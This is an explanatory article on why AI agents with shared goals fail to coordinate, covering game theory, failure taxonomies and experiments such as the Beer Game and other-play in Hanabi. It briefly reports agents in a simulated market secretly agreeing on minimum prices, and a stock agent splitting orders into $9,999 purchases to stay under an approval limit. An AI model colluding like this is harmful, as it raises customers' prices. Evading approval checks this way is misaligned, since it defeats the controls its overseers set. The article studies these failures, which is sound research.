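# Miscoordination risks among AI agents and the proposed ways to reduce them

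## What it means for AI agents to fail to coordinate

Miscoordination happens when several agents want the same result but fail to achieve it because their choices do not fit together. For example, a firm might use two AI agents to buy parts, one for the assembly line and one for the repair shop. When the stock of a certain bearing falls below the reorder level, both agents see the low count and each orders 500. The warehouse receives 1,000 bearings, twice what the firm needs. Either agent working alone would have ordered the right amount, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

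An *agent* here is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with some independence. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, so the two buying agents have the same principal, the firm.

The bearings example is invented, but Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) studied something close to it in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*. They put AI agents into the Beer Game, a business-school exercise from the 1960s in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next firm up the chain. All four want to minimize the chain's total cost, but they cannot talk, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive. Many human players forget to count the beer they have ordered but not yet received, which is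 roughly the same mistake as in the bearings example.

When AI agents played the supply-chain game, small differences in their orders grew along the chain from retailers, which ordered fairly steadily, to factories, which ordered erratically, even when customer demand was the same in every run. Without shared information, many older models had costs roughly ten times those of student teams. The best set-up, a newer model with shared data and limits on orders, had costs up to 80% lower than the students'. Long and colleagues attributed most of the improvement to the choice of model, though shared information and spending limits also helped.

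### Payoffs, equilibria and conventions

The vocabulary for such cases comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A *payoff* is a number for how good one participant considers an outcome. It can represent things other than money, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* mentions being the winner and feeling guilt as examples.

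Suppose two cars approach each other on a road with no markings. Each driver keeps to the left or to the right. If both keep left, or both keep right, they pass safely; otherwise they collide. In each cell below, the first number is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

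An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only their own choice. Both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, because a driver who switches sides alone drops from a payoff of 1 to 0. The payoffs are the same in both, so they give the drivers no reason to prefer one side. If each driver tosses a coin, they pass safely only half the time, even though both fully understand the situation and neither wishes the other harm.

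Real drivers do far better because they share a *convention*, one of several patterns of behaviour that would work. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known analysis of conventions in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis saw a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. Everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and would have followed some other pattern if the others had. Lewis also required all this to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

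A convention works only within a group that shares it. An agent that has learned a good convention in one group can cause accidents by following it in another, just as a skilled British driver can by keeping left in France.

With the bearings, unlike on the road, the agents need to do *different* things. One should order and the other hold back, and the firm does not care which. Agents built on the same model tend to reason alike, which would help on the road but makes this problem harder. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment by the AI company in which 30 agents running on one model all began work on a computer game at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, with exactly the same name.

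### The stag hunt

The two safe outcomes on the road are equally good, but in many other situations one outcome is better for everybody and riskier to aim for. The standard model is the stag hunt, which *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) traces to a story by Rousseau. In the story, hunters can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, and any of them may be tempted away by a passing hare. In Skyrms's version, a hunter who goes after hare gets a payoff of 3 whatever the other hunter does. A hunter who goes after stag gets 4 if the other does too, and nothing if he tries it alone.

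| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

There are again two equilibria. If both hunt stag, a hunter who leaves for a hare gets 3 instead of 4. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag alone gets 0 instead of 3.

Which to choose depends on what a hunter expects of the partner. Let *p* be the probability, in hunter A's estimate, that B will hunt stag. Then stag pays A on average

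4 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p*,

while hare pays 3 for certain. Stag is worth choosing only if 4*p* > 3, that is, if *p* is above 3/4. A hunter who thinks the partner equally likely to do either expects 2 from the stag and sensibly takes the hare. So does a hunter who is 70% confident, since that gives only 2.8. Two hunters who each think the other will *probably* cooperate can thus both go home with hares.

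This failure is harder to notice than a collision. Each hunter misses one point they could have gained, and there is no visible evidence, such as a pile of surplus bearings.

The two games also need different remedies. On the road, a driver should keep right as soon as the other seems more likely than not to do so, so even a weak rule will be enough. In the stag hunt, a rule has to raise each hunter's confidence that the other will hunt stag above 3/4, unless somebody changes the payoffs, for instance by having the hunters pay one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related difference pointed out by the philosopher Seumas Miller, who argues that hunting hare is not a convention in Lewis's sense. Hunters stay with hare out of caution, and because a hare hunter gets the same payoff whatever the partner does, neither has a reason to prefer that the other hunt hare too.

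### Whose goals, and how alike

The road example is a *common-interest setting* because all the agents rank the outcomes identically. In a *mixed-motive setting*, their interests partly overlap and partly diverge. Strictly speaking, the stag hunt is mixed-motive. Both hunters most prefer to share the stag, but if they make different choices, each would rather be the one who hunts hare.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the most widely used definition of miscoordination. Agents miscoordinate when they have a mutual and clear objective but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. The size of the failure is the difference between the outcome the agents achieved and the best one they could have achieved together.

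Hammond and colleagues require agents in a miscoordination problem to have identical preferences, not just symmetric ones. Two agents that each want a prize only one of them can win have symmetric preferences, because swapping their names would leave the situation unchanged, but one agent's success is the other's failure. If the two agents were instead on a team that could only win the prize together, their preferences would be identical.

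The condition is needed because agents with different rankings may disagree about which outcome is best, and then "the best they could have got together" has no clear meaning. People seldom meet the condition. Two players on one football team both want to win, and each may also want to be the one who scores. But a firm can give a hundred AI agents exactly the same objective.

Hammond and colleagues then loosen the condition to include agents whose objectives are only approximately the same, and settings with a substantial element of common interest. Their example is two self-driving cars on the same road, where the harm from a crash far outweighs anything either could gain from risky overtaking. The stag hunt also meets this looser condition.

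It is easy to see what identical preferences would change there. Suppose both hunters work for one principal, who keeps the whole catch, and both care only about the total. Two stag hunters now bring in 8, two hare hunters 6, and a mismatched pair 3. Stag is the better choice when

8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 6(1 − *p*),

which works out at *p* > 3/8. Sharing the goal has halved the confidence an agent needs. It has not removed the problem, though: an agent that is nearly sure its partner will go for the hare still does best to do likewise, and the principal gets 6 where 8 was available.

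*Conflict* is one of two other failures that are easy to confuse with miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues define it as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting for which there was an alternative that would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. This definition covers much more than fighting. They imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If every assistant did this, nobody could get a table, even though each assistant would be serving its own user faithfully.

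*Collusion* is cooperation between agents that should not cooperate, at someone else's expense. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a simulated market, where each paid the same wholesale price and was told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They coordinated very well, but customers would have paid higher prices as a result.

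The same events can count as different kinds of failure depending on what the agents want. If the assembly line and the repair shop had separate budgets, each buying agent might put off ordering bearings in the hope that the other would pay for them, and the firm might run out. A rule about who orders what would be enough in the original case, but agents with separate budgets would also need a reason to follow it.

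### The agents in question

Most of the recent research concerns *language-model agents*. A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and it can use that ability to answer questions, write code or draw up plans. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a memory and tools, such as a search engine or an ordering system. They also add what the textbook *Natural Language Processing* (2026) calls a decision-making cycle, which determines how the agent uses the model, tools and memory to reach its goal.

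Much of the earlier work instead used *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to higher rewards. It may need an enormous number of attempts. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that a language-model agent can skip this trial and error and start from a written description of the task.

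A reinforcement learner picks up its habits in practice, often with a fixed set of partners, while a language-model agent brings habits from the text it was trained on. Hayler and colleagues found that the wording of a task alone could change a language-model agent's choices. The two methods can also be combined. Long and colleagues trained their language models further by reinforcement learning, using a reward based on costs across the supply chain.

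### Where groups of agents work

Groups of such agents are already moving quickly from research prototypes into full-scale use in software engineering, scientific discovery and finance, according to *Agents in the Wild* (Yang, Santus and colleagues, 2026). Programming is probably the clearest case. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that several leading AI laboratories offer teams of agents that work together on one body of code. It warns that without careful organisation, such agents may overwrite one another's work or, as with the double order, produce the same thing twice.

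These teams usually serve one principal, and Hammond and colleagues expect common-interest settings to arise most often in that case. A principal may want several agents because parts of a job must happen at once, the job is too complex for one agent, or a spare is useful if one fails. But agents from different developers also interact. Hayler and colleagues give the examples of Cursor, a programming tool where agents powered by different companies' models write code together, and public roads, where cars developed by Waymo, Tesla and Wayve have to get past one another.

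Security teams may be the next to face coordination failures among agents. *Cybersecurity Agent Collisions Are Coming And Could Be 'Very Ugly'* (Alspach, 2026) cites a forecast by James Robinson, security chief of the software company Netskope, that six agents might all respond at once to a single report of a suspicious email. Robinson was not describing an actual incident.

Agents that share a goal and can write to one another should find it easier to coordinate, since one can announce what it will do and the rest can fit in, and none has a reason to lie. Hammond and colleagues make this point, and they expected miscoordination to ease as AI systems got better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They also named the exceptions: decisions too fast for discussion, messages that cost too much or would reveal private information, and agents that do not realise there is anything to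 discuss. The buying agents fall into the last group, because neither knew that the other was looking at the same shelf.

Newer evidence only partly supports the expectation that more capable models will coordinate better. Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that coordination does not arise naturally from greater intelligence, and Hayler and colleagues found that more capable models did not reliably coordinate better with unfamiliar partners. In the Beer Game, however, better models made the largest difference.

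Findings about coordination failures come from different kinds of work. Some researchers classify failures by analysing the concepts involved, which clarifies the questions but doesn't show how often failures occur. Game theorists prove what follows from stated assumptions about agents and their payoffs. Some computer scientists train simulated learners in small artificial worlds and observe which habits emerge, while others run controlled experiments on language-model agents, where they can change one condition at a time. Records of working systems are the scarcest evidence and the hardest to interpret, but they come from settings where failures would have real consequences.

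## Classifications of coordination failure and what each is based on

The main classifications of failure among AI agents differ largely because their creators began with different questions. If two agents both order bearings and end up with 500 too many, an engineer will want to know what made both of them order, a manager will want to know who can stop it happening again, and a theorist may ask whether the agents really had the same goal. All the classifications are based on analysis of concepts and examples, which can show that two failures are different and need different remedies, but not how common either one is.

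### Sorting failures by goals

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how similar the agents' goals are. If people want competition, as they do among sellers in a market, the failure is collusion. If they want cooperation, the failure is called miscoordination when the agents share a goal, and conflict when their goals only partly overlap. The scheme leaves out cooperation among agents with completely opposed goals, because one agent can gain only what another loses, so no outcome is better for all of them.

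Under this scheme, the double order is miscoordination. The label is informative about the agents' motives. Neither agent gained anything from the surplus, so the firm can look for a missing rule before looking for a bad incentive. But the label doesn't explain how the mistake happened.

Hammond and colleagues list seven causes of failure, called *risk factors*, which are largely independent of the agents' goals. The right-hand column of the table illustrates each one with an invented example involving the firm's two buying agents.

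| Risk factor | What it means | How it could affect the buying agents |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | Each agent knows about its own order but not the other's |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections change the whole group's behaviour | The firm connects ten more agents to the same stock list, and all of them order |
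| Selection pressures | Training, or users' choices between agents, favours bad habits | The firm keeps whichever agents never run out, and so favours hasty ordering |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | After the surplus both agents hold back, and the next shortage goes unfilled |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others believe | One agent offers to order, but the other does not rely on it and orders too |
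| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Hard to apply here |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents open new routes for attack | An intruder falsifies the stock count |

Hammond and colleagues warn that the list is incomplete and that its entries overlap. For example, one conflict might begin because one agent knows more than another, escalate through a feedback loop, and continue because neither side trusts the other's promises.

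Only one of the scheme's thirteen case studies concerns miscoordination. It is about cars making way for an ambulance and also illustrates information asymmetries and selection pressures.

### Three forms of miscoordination

The ambulance case is an example of *incompatible strategies*, the first of three forms of miscoordination that Hammond and colleagues describe. Each agent's plan would work if its partner followed the same plan, but the partner follows a different one. Developers of game-playing programs can mostly ignore this problem when two players are in pure competition. An equilibrium strategy then guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, so developers can build a very strong program without knowing whom it will face. Agents with a shared goal have no such guarantee. They may have a vast number of good solutions that are incompatible with each other, and the problem is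 worse if each agent sees only part of the situation.

Hammond and colleagues further trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on different driving rules. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Another model described road scenes to them, and each chose what to do. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while models without the extra training failed in only 2 of 40. The researchers chose conflicting rules on purpose, so the results don't estimate how often agents would fail on real roads. They show that agents can fail to coordinate because of what they have learned, even though similar models without that training usually succeed.

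*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out whose action caused a result, and it affects agents that learn. Suppose the firm gives its two buying agents a single joint score. The score drops after the double order, but neither agent can tell from the drop which of them should have held back. Agents that serve different principals have a further difficulty, because they may never have trained together and have to apply what they learned from earlier partners to new ones.

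*Limited interactions* covers agents that have had little or no chance to learn about each other. They can still coordinate if they can exchange messages or if they have a *correlation device*, a signal that both can see, such as a traffic light. Without either, they face *zero-shot coordination*, which means coordinating well with a partner they haven't trained with or made an agreement with.

The double order is an example of both incompatible strategies and limited interactions. Ordering when the count is low is a good plan only if the other agent does something else, and the two agents had no contact that would have let them discover they were both following it.

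Hammond and colleagues also suggest three directions for research, one of which is communication. Besides being able to send messages, agents have to recognise that there is something to coordinate and connect words to actions in the same way. If one buying agent uses "ordered" for a request it has submitted and the other uses it for a purchase the supplier has confirmed, they can exchange accurate messages and still buy too many bearings. Where safety is at stake, Hammond and colleagues suggest communication protocols, which people could design or the agents could invent.

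Norms and conventions can help when agents can communicate too little or not at all. Norms that people design must be ones that agents can understand and somebody can enforce. Norms may also emerge by themselves. Hammond and colleagues cite 2020 work by Köster and others in which reinforcement learners established conventions and switched between them, sometimes doing worse on their own objectives as a result. They also cite a 2019 finding by Hadfield-Menell and others that even "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's payoff, can help a group adapt by giving agents more to observe about one another. It is less clear how well a convention survives when its followers meet a population with a different one.

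The remaining direction is *modelling other agents*, which means predicting their actions, beliefs and intentions. Hammond and colleagues think this may be easier for agents derived from the same underlying model. Prediction alone would not solve the buying agents' problem, because if each expects the other to order and so holds back, the firm gets no bearings.

### Where the two main remedies fit

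Hammond and colleagues' scheme lists peer incentivisation, in which agents reward or penalise one another, as a research direction under conflict. It lists information design, in which someone chooses what to tell each agent, under information asymmetries. It lists neither under miscoordination, so anyone who proposes them as remedies for miscoordination has to explain why they would work there.

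Peer incentivisation is naturally suited to conflict. If an agent profits from an action that harms the others, a payment can make that action unprofitable. Agents with exactly the same goal have no such profit to remove. Suppose the two hunters work for one principal and care only about the total catch. If one promises the other a hare for staying at his post, neither has a new reason to do anything, because handing over the hare doesn't change the total.

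Payments can help, however, when goals are only nearly the same, as in the original stag hunt, where each hunter counts his own catch. Suppose each promises to pay the other an amount *t* if he goes after hare while the other is hunting stag. As before, let *p* be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Stag now pays on average

4*p* + *t*(1 − *p*),

and hare pays 3 − *tp*. Stag is the better choice when

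*p* > (3 − *t*)/4.

If *t* is 1, a hunter needs to be only 50% confident that his partner will hunt stag, down from 75%. If the promise persuades both to hunt stag, neither has to pay.

Peer incentivisation, in which agents reward one another, might also help with credit assignment. An agent that can see what its partner did could reward the helpful action directly, which would teach the partner more clearly than a score for the whole team. This could work even when the agents share a goal, provided that they learn from the rewards they receive. By early 2025, researchers had tried it only on fairly simple reinforcement learners, and Hammond and colleagues found that it had not really been extended to language-model agents.

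The extension is easier to justify for information design, because Hammond and colleagues state that information asymmetries can cause failures whether or not the agents share a goal. But most of the theory concerns persuasion, in which a designer knows more than a single agent and wants to influence it. If the designer and the agents all want the same thing, it may seem obvious that the designer should share all its information with every agent.

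The bearings example shows why that can be a mistake. Both agents saw the same accurate stock count and responded sensibly. The firm could have prevented the surplus by showing the low count to only one agent, or by showing it to both with a correlation device, such as a note naming the agent that should order.

### Sorting failures by cause

Other researchers classify failures by what goes wrong inside a system more than by whose goals differ. David Manheim's 2019 classification is based on *over-optimisation*, in which a system pursues a target so hard that its behaviour departs from what its designers intended. According to Hammond and colleagues, this can happen when the system meets improbable inputs, when conditions change to a new regime, when measurements are wrong, or when the system's internal picture of the world is inaccurate. Manheim used the idea to introduce a range of technical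 failures among multiple agents.

It fits the reorder rule quite well. Ordering 500 bearings whenever the count is low is a stand-in for the firm's goal of having enough bearings at a reasonable cost. The rule works with one buyer, but adding a second is a change of regime. The stock count is also a faulty measure of supply because it leaves out bearings already on order. A simple fix is to include those bearings in the count, although this fails if both agents order at the same instant.

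Over-optimisation is much less helpful for explaining the problem on the unmarked road. The two drivers have no way to settle on a side, but neither has pushed a target too far or measured anything wrongly. Hammond and colleagues say more generally that the approach helps with some multi-agent risks but does not neatly capture them all.

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, produced a more practical list. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, wrote for organisations that control all their own agents and want to identify what could go wrong and measure how likely it is. They describe six failure modes:

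- *Cascading reliability failures*: one agent makes an error, and others accept it and build on it.
- *Inter-agent communication failures*: agents misread, lose or ignore what others tell them.
- *Monoculture collapse*: agents based on similar models make the same mistake together.
- *Conformity bias*: agents reinforce one another's errors until the group agrees on something false.
- *Deficient theory of mind*: an agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows, wants or will do.
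- *Mixed-motive dynamics*: agents sensibly pursue separate objectives and produce a poor result for the organisation.

The double order could fit three categories on this list. Reid and colleagues list duplicated work as a result of both communication failures and deficient theory of mind. Monoculture may also have contributed, if the two agents run on the same model and so reacted to the low count in the same way. Deficient theory of mind is probably the best description, because the agents sent no messages that could be misread, and neither considered that the other might be about to order.

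Each diagnosis suggests a different test. A firm could test for monoculture by replacing one of the models and seeing whether the double orders stop, or for a theory-of-mind problem by asking each agent what it expects the other to do. This makes the list more useful than the label "miscoordination" alone, though it doesn't settle which diagnosis is right.

Reid and colleagues' own example of deficient theory of mind is also about purchasing. A retailer has one agent that forecasts sales, one that orders stock and one that sets prices. The forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for old games consoles and tells the other two. The ordering agent buys heavily, assuming prices will stay the same, while the pricing agent raises them by 250%. Customers lose interest just as the consoles arrive. Neither the ordering agent nor the pricing agent anticipated how the other would respond to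 the forecast. Communicating the forecast better would not have helped, because both had already received it.

A similar example falls under mixed-motive dynamics. One agent must keep products in stock, and another must minimise the money tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent marks its orders as critical, the cash agent requires approval for anything over $10,000, and the stock agent starts splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts. Each agent understands the other well enough to counter its moves, so improving their theory of mind might make the problem worse.

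### Sorting failures by who governs the agents

In August 2026 the Australian government's industry department published a second classification from the Gradient Institute. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by the least amount of common governance that binds any two interacting agents. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, and any shared standards are voluntary.

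This classification is based on who can act. An organisation can use it to find the controls within its reach, and a policymaker can use it to find risks that no existing body can deal with. For each level, Reid and colleagues list conditions that make failure more likely, the failures themselves, and measures to prevent or limit them. They present these as a selection, not a complete list.

Reid and colleagues locate miscoordination under singular governance at *handoffs*, the points where one agent passes work to another. In their example, an employee asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a sentence that omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Reid and colleagues recommend *structured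 handoffs*, in which agents pass information in a fixed form. The booking agent would then have seen an empty box for the departure airport and stopped to ask.

A fixed form is less reliable between organisations. Reid and colleagues imagine a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent sharing a coffee order that lists the quantity as 18 and the date as 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier prepares 18 crates for 3 July. Each agent uses the form correctly by its own conventions. The organisations therefore also need to agree on what the entries mean, and neither can impose an agreement alone.

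For the double order, the manager's question has a clear answer under this classification. One firm controls both agents, so it can fix the problem without anyone else's consent. The answer might change if the assembly line and the repair shop each configured their own agent, because Reid and colleagues say that a division or even a team can count as an organisation for the purposes of federated governance.

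It is less helpful about the cause. The buying agents never handed anything to each other, so a better form for handoffs would not have helped. Two of the risk factors come closer to describing the cause. *Correlated decision-making* means many agents react to the same signal in the same way, and *substrate coupling* means agents affect one another through a shared environment without exchanging messages. But Reid and colleagues introduce both under federated governance and connect them with problems such as exhausted resources and unstable markets, not with miscoordination.

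Silent contact may be the usual kind inside firms. Reid and colleagues concluded from interviews with companies in 2026 that few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents, and that agents working for different people were more likely to interact through shared documents, calendars and code. A stock list is one such document.

### Overlaps, gaps and missing tests

These schemes use the word "miscoordination" differently. For Hammond and colleagues, it requires agents to have the same goal, or nearly the same. The Gradient Institute's 2025 list includes it among the results of mixed motives, while in the 2026 classification it is mainly a matter of misunderstood handoffs. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) summarise another scheme, which several of them developed with Bisconti, that sorts risks by scale. In that scheme, "coordination failure"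 occurs in groups of agents that have inconsistent ideas of a task, and "miscoordination" occurs at the level of whole systems, where policies that make sense locally cause harm globally.

The double order fits neither entry well. It does not match the description of coordination failure, because the buying agents had the same idea of the task. It resembles miscoordination in that the agents' behaviour made sense locally but harmed the firm. But according to Pierucci and colleagues, correcting individual agents no longer restores order at that level, whereas the firm could solve its problem by telling one agent to stop buying bearings.

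Because of these differences, counts of miscoordination from different sources are not safely comparable. For example, Reid and colleagues report that about one in three failures in a study of multi-agent systems was miscoordination, but their figure includes cases where an agent's actions did not match its stated reasoning, which can also happen when an agent works alone.

Measuring miscoordination by how far agents fall short of the best result can count a plain error as a coordination failure. In another example from the 2025 report, Reid and colleagues describe a forecasting agent that misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. The agents responsible for materials, factory schedules and lorries then all prepare for the larger number. They share a goal and fall far short of the best result, so by Hammond and colleagues' measure they have miscoordinated badly, even though their actions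 fit together perfectly. Hammond and colleagues partly allow for this by treating failures that come from incompetence or vulnerability under the risk factors. A firm that looked only at the size of its loss could still mistake a reading error for a coordination problem and spend money on the wrong repair.

None of the schemes provides failure rates, so they can help people decide what to look for in a new system but not estimate how likely it is. Predictions would need tests for each category, and few exist for miscoordination. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 sets of safety tests published up to March 2026. Nine focus on multi-agent risks, mostly collusion, leaks of private information and attacks through compromised agents. Li and colleagues count miscoordination as a multi-agent risk, but they found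 no test of how coordination risks develop over long periods in working systems, or of how errors cascade between agents. They excluded tests that measure only performance, so their count would omit a test that measures only how well agents complete a joint task.

A model's good result on one kind of risk is a poor guide to its result on another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four sets of tests, covering harmful requests, hidden malicious instructions and the pursuit of targets at the expense of rules. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's *W*, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The value was 0.10, which gave no evidence of agreement. These were tests of single agents, but they give little reason to expect that a model that resists collusion will also be good at sharing out work.

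### Whether better models will solve the problem

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI improves, though they say it may still be a risk in the near term. They think conflict and collusion, however, might get worse.

Agents with the same goal miss the best outcome mainly because they lack ability, whereas agents with different goals can use greater ability against each other. In the Gradient Institute's 2025 report, Reid and colleagues similarly expect mixed-motive risks to grow as agents get better at achieving their individual objectives.

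Pierucci and colleagues also consider miscoordination the easier problem, but expect a different remedy. They call it a "proper failure", in which agents do not reach their objectives, and they think communication standards, shared conventions and better error handling can reduce it. In their view, conflict and collusion arise when agents succeed in maximising their own payoffs, and addressing them requires institutions that monitor and penalise agents.

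Pierucci and colleagues prove that if the penalty for departing from the best joint outcome is larger than anything an agent could gain by departing, no agent will have a reason to depart. Penalties therefore suit problems in which agents can gain by departing better than they suit the unmarked road. Drivers there have no reason to depart even without a penalty, because keeping left and keeping right are both already equilibria. A penalty could help them only by making one side unattractive, which amounts to enforcing a convention.

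If more capable models would solve the problem, a firm can wait for the next one, but if the solution is standards, somebody has to write them and persuade others to adopt them. Engineers at the software company GitHub favour the second view, attributing unreliable coordination between agents to "missing structure, not model capability" in a passage that Reid and colleagues quote. The ambulance experiment also supports this view, since the extra training that caused the failures had given the two models different rules. The Beer Game, where the choice of model mattered most, is evidence for the capability view.

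Some of this disagreement may come from mixing two kinds of problem. Greater ability helps an agent with anything it can work out for itself, such as that the beer it has ordered will eventually arrive, but not when nothing in the situation favours one answer over another, as on the unmarked road.

The buying agents face both kinds. A more capable agent might check for other orders before placing its own, which would usually be enough. But if both agents check at the same moment, neither finds an order and both buy 500 bearings. To prevent that, the firm needs a rule in its ordering system that lets only one agent at a time check the stock and buy.

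## What game theory says about failure among agents with the same goal

The unmarked road shows one way agents with the same goal can miss the best result. Game theorists and computer scientists have found three more. Agents may settle for a solution that is safe but worse, draw the wrong lesson from a shared score, or hold back because each is unsure what the other knows.

### Many equally good solutions

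*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the driver's problem with a lever game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. They score a point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers have no labels, so the players can only guess, and they match one time in ten.

If one lever's reward drops to 0.9 while the other nine still give 1, the game becomes far easier. Both players can identify the 0.9 lever because it is the only one with that reward, and they earn 0.9 every time by pulling it. If they instead guess among the other nine, they match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average.

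Developers often train game-playing agents by *self-play*, in which a program improves by playing against or alongside itself. In the lever game, such a program settles on one of the nine better levers, never the one that pays 0.9, and scores a perfect 1. Hu and colleagues repeated the training 30 times and tested the agents in *cross-play*, where agents from separate training runs play together. These agents entirely failed to coordinate.

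People often solve coordination problems using names and associations. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where you would go to meet a friend you had lost in New York City, and some places come to mind sooner than others. Hu and colleagues deliberately rule out such clues, so their agents can use only the structure of the game.

Their training method, *other-play*, teaches an agent to pull the 0.9 lever. The agent still practises with itself, but in each round the program shuffles the labels of the nine interchangeable levers separately for each player. An agent that always pulls "lever 3" earns only 0.11 on average, because its partner's "lever 3" could be any of the nine. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent to swap with, so pulling it still earns 0.9.

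Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average score when the two players follow strategies π₁ and π₂. Self-play searches for the pair of strategies that maximizes J(π₁, π₂). Other-play searches for the pair that maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged.

Hu and colleagues also tried other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give limited hints about colour and number. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so other-play shuffles them. Some agents were also trained to predict whether each of their own cards was safe to play.

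| Training | Average score in self-play | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores alone show no difference between these agents. The prediction task, which has nothing to do with symmetry, helped slightly more than other-play did alone. Hu and colleagues think it encouraged agents to act on what they knew about the cards, so arbitrary colour codes were probably not the whole problem. In a small test, 20 members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

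Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best training method that independent developers could agree on. But Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that the proof of this claim assumes other-play has only one best solution, when it can have more than one.

Other-play can leave two plans tied. Suppose two agents face two identical levers, pull twice, and happen to match the first time. They can now both stay with the same lever or both switch, and either plan is certain to work if both follow it. Relabelling the levers can't turn staying into switching, so other-play doesn't favour either plan. One agent may learn to stay and another to switch, and if they are paired, they will fail to match on the second pull.

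Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-breaking rule to other-play and proved that the combination is optimal. They then argued that this defeats the purpose of zero-shot coordination, in which agents are supposed to coordinate without agreeing on an arbitrary tie-break in advance. They also suggested that unresolved ties might explain why other-play agents scored more than eight points lower in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi.

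Another, more practical limitation of other-play is that someone has to tell the program which relabellings are harmless. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, developed a way to learn them. They also widened the search to any relabelling that turns one top-scoring strategy into another, even if it changes the game's details. For example, one joint choice might earn a point immediately and another might earn the same point a step later. The two are not strictly interchangeable, but agents have no reason to prefer either, so they could still make different choices. Agents trained with the wider set coordinated better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with relabellings that leave the game unchanged.

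### Safe but worse solutions

Players in the lever game are right to give up a tenth of a point for certainty. In the stag hunt, similar caution leaves both hunters with the worse of two equilibria. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named the two considerations in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if it is better for every player than any other equilibrium, and *risk-dominant* if it is, roughly, the safer choice for players who are unsure what the others will do.

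In a game with two players and two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses each player would suffer by deviating alone. When both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare loses 1 point (4 − 3), so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. When both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag loses 3 points, so the product is 3 × 3 = 9. Hunting hare is therefore risk-dominant, even though hunting stag is payoff-dominant. When the players are in the same position, as here, the risk-dominant action is also the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either action.

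Laboratory experiments suggest that people, too, tend towards the safer equilibrium. *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* (2000) reports that in simple two-player coordination games, players who did not communicate moved towards an equilibrium that was worse for both of them.

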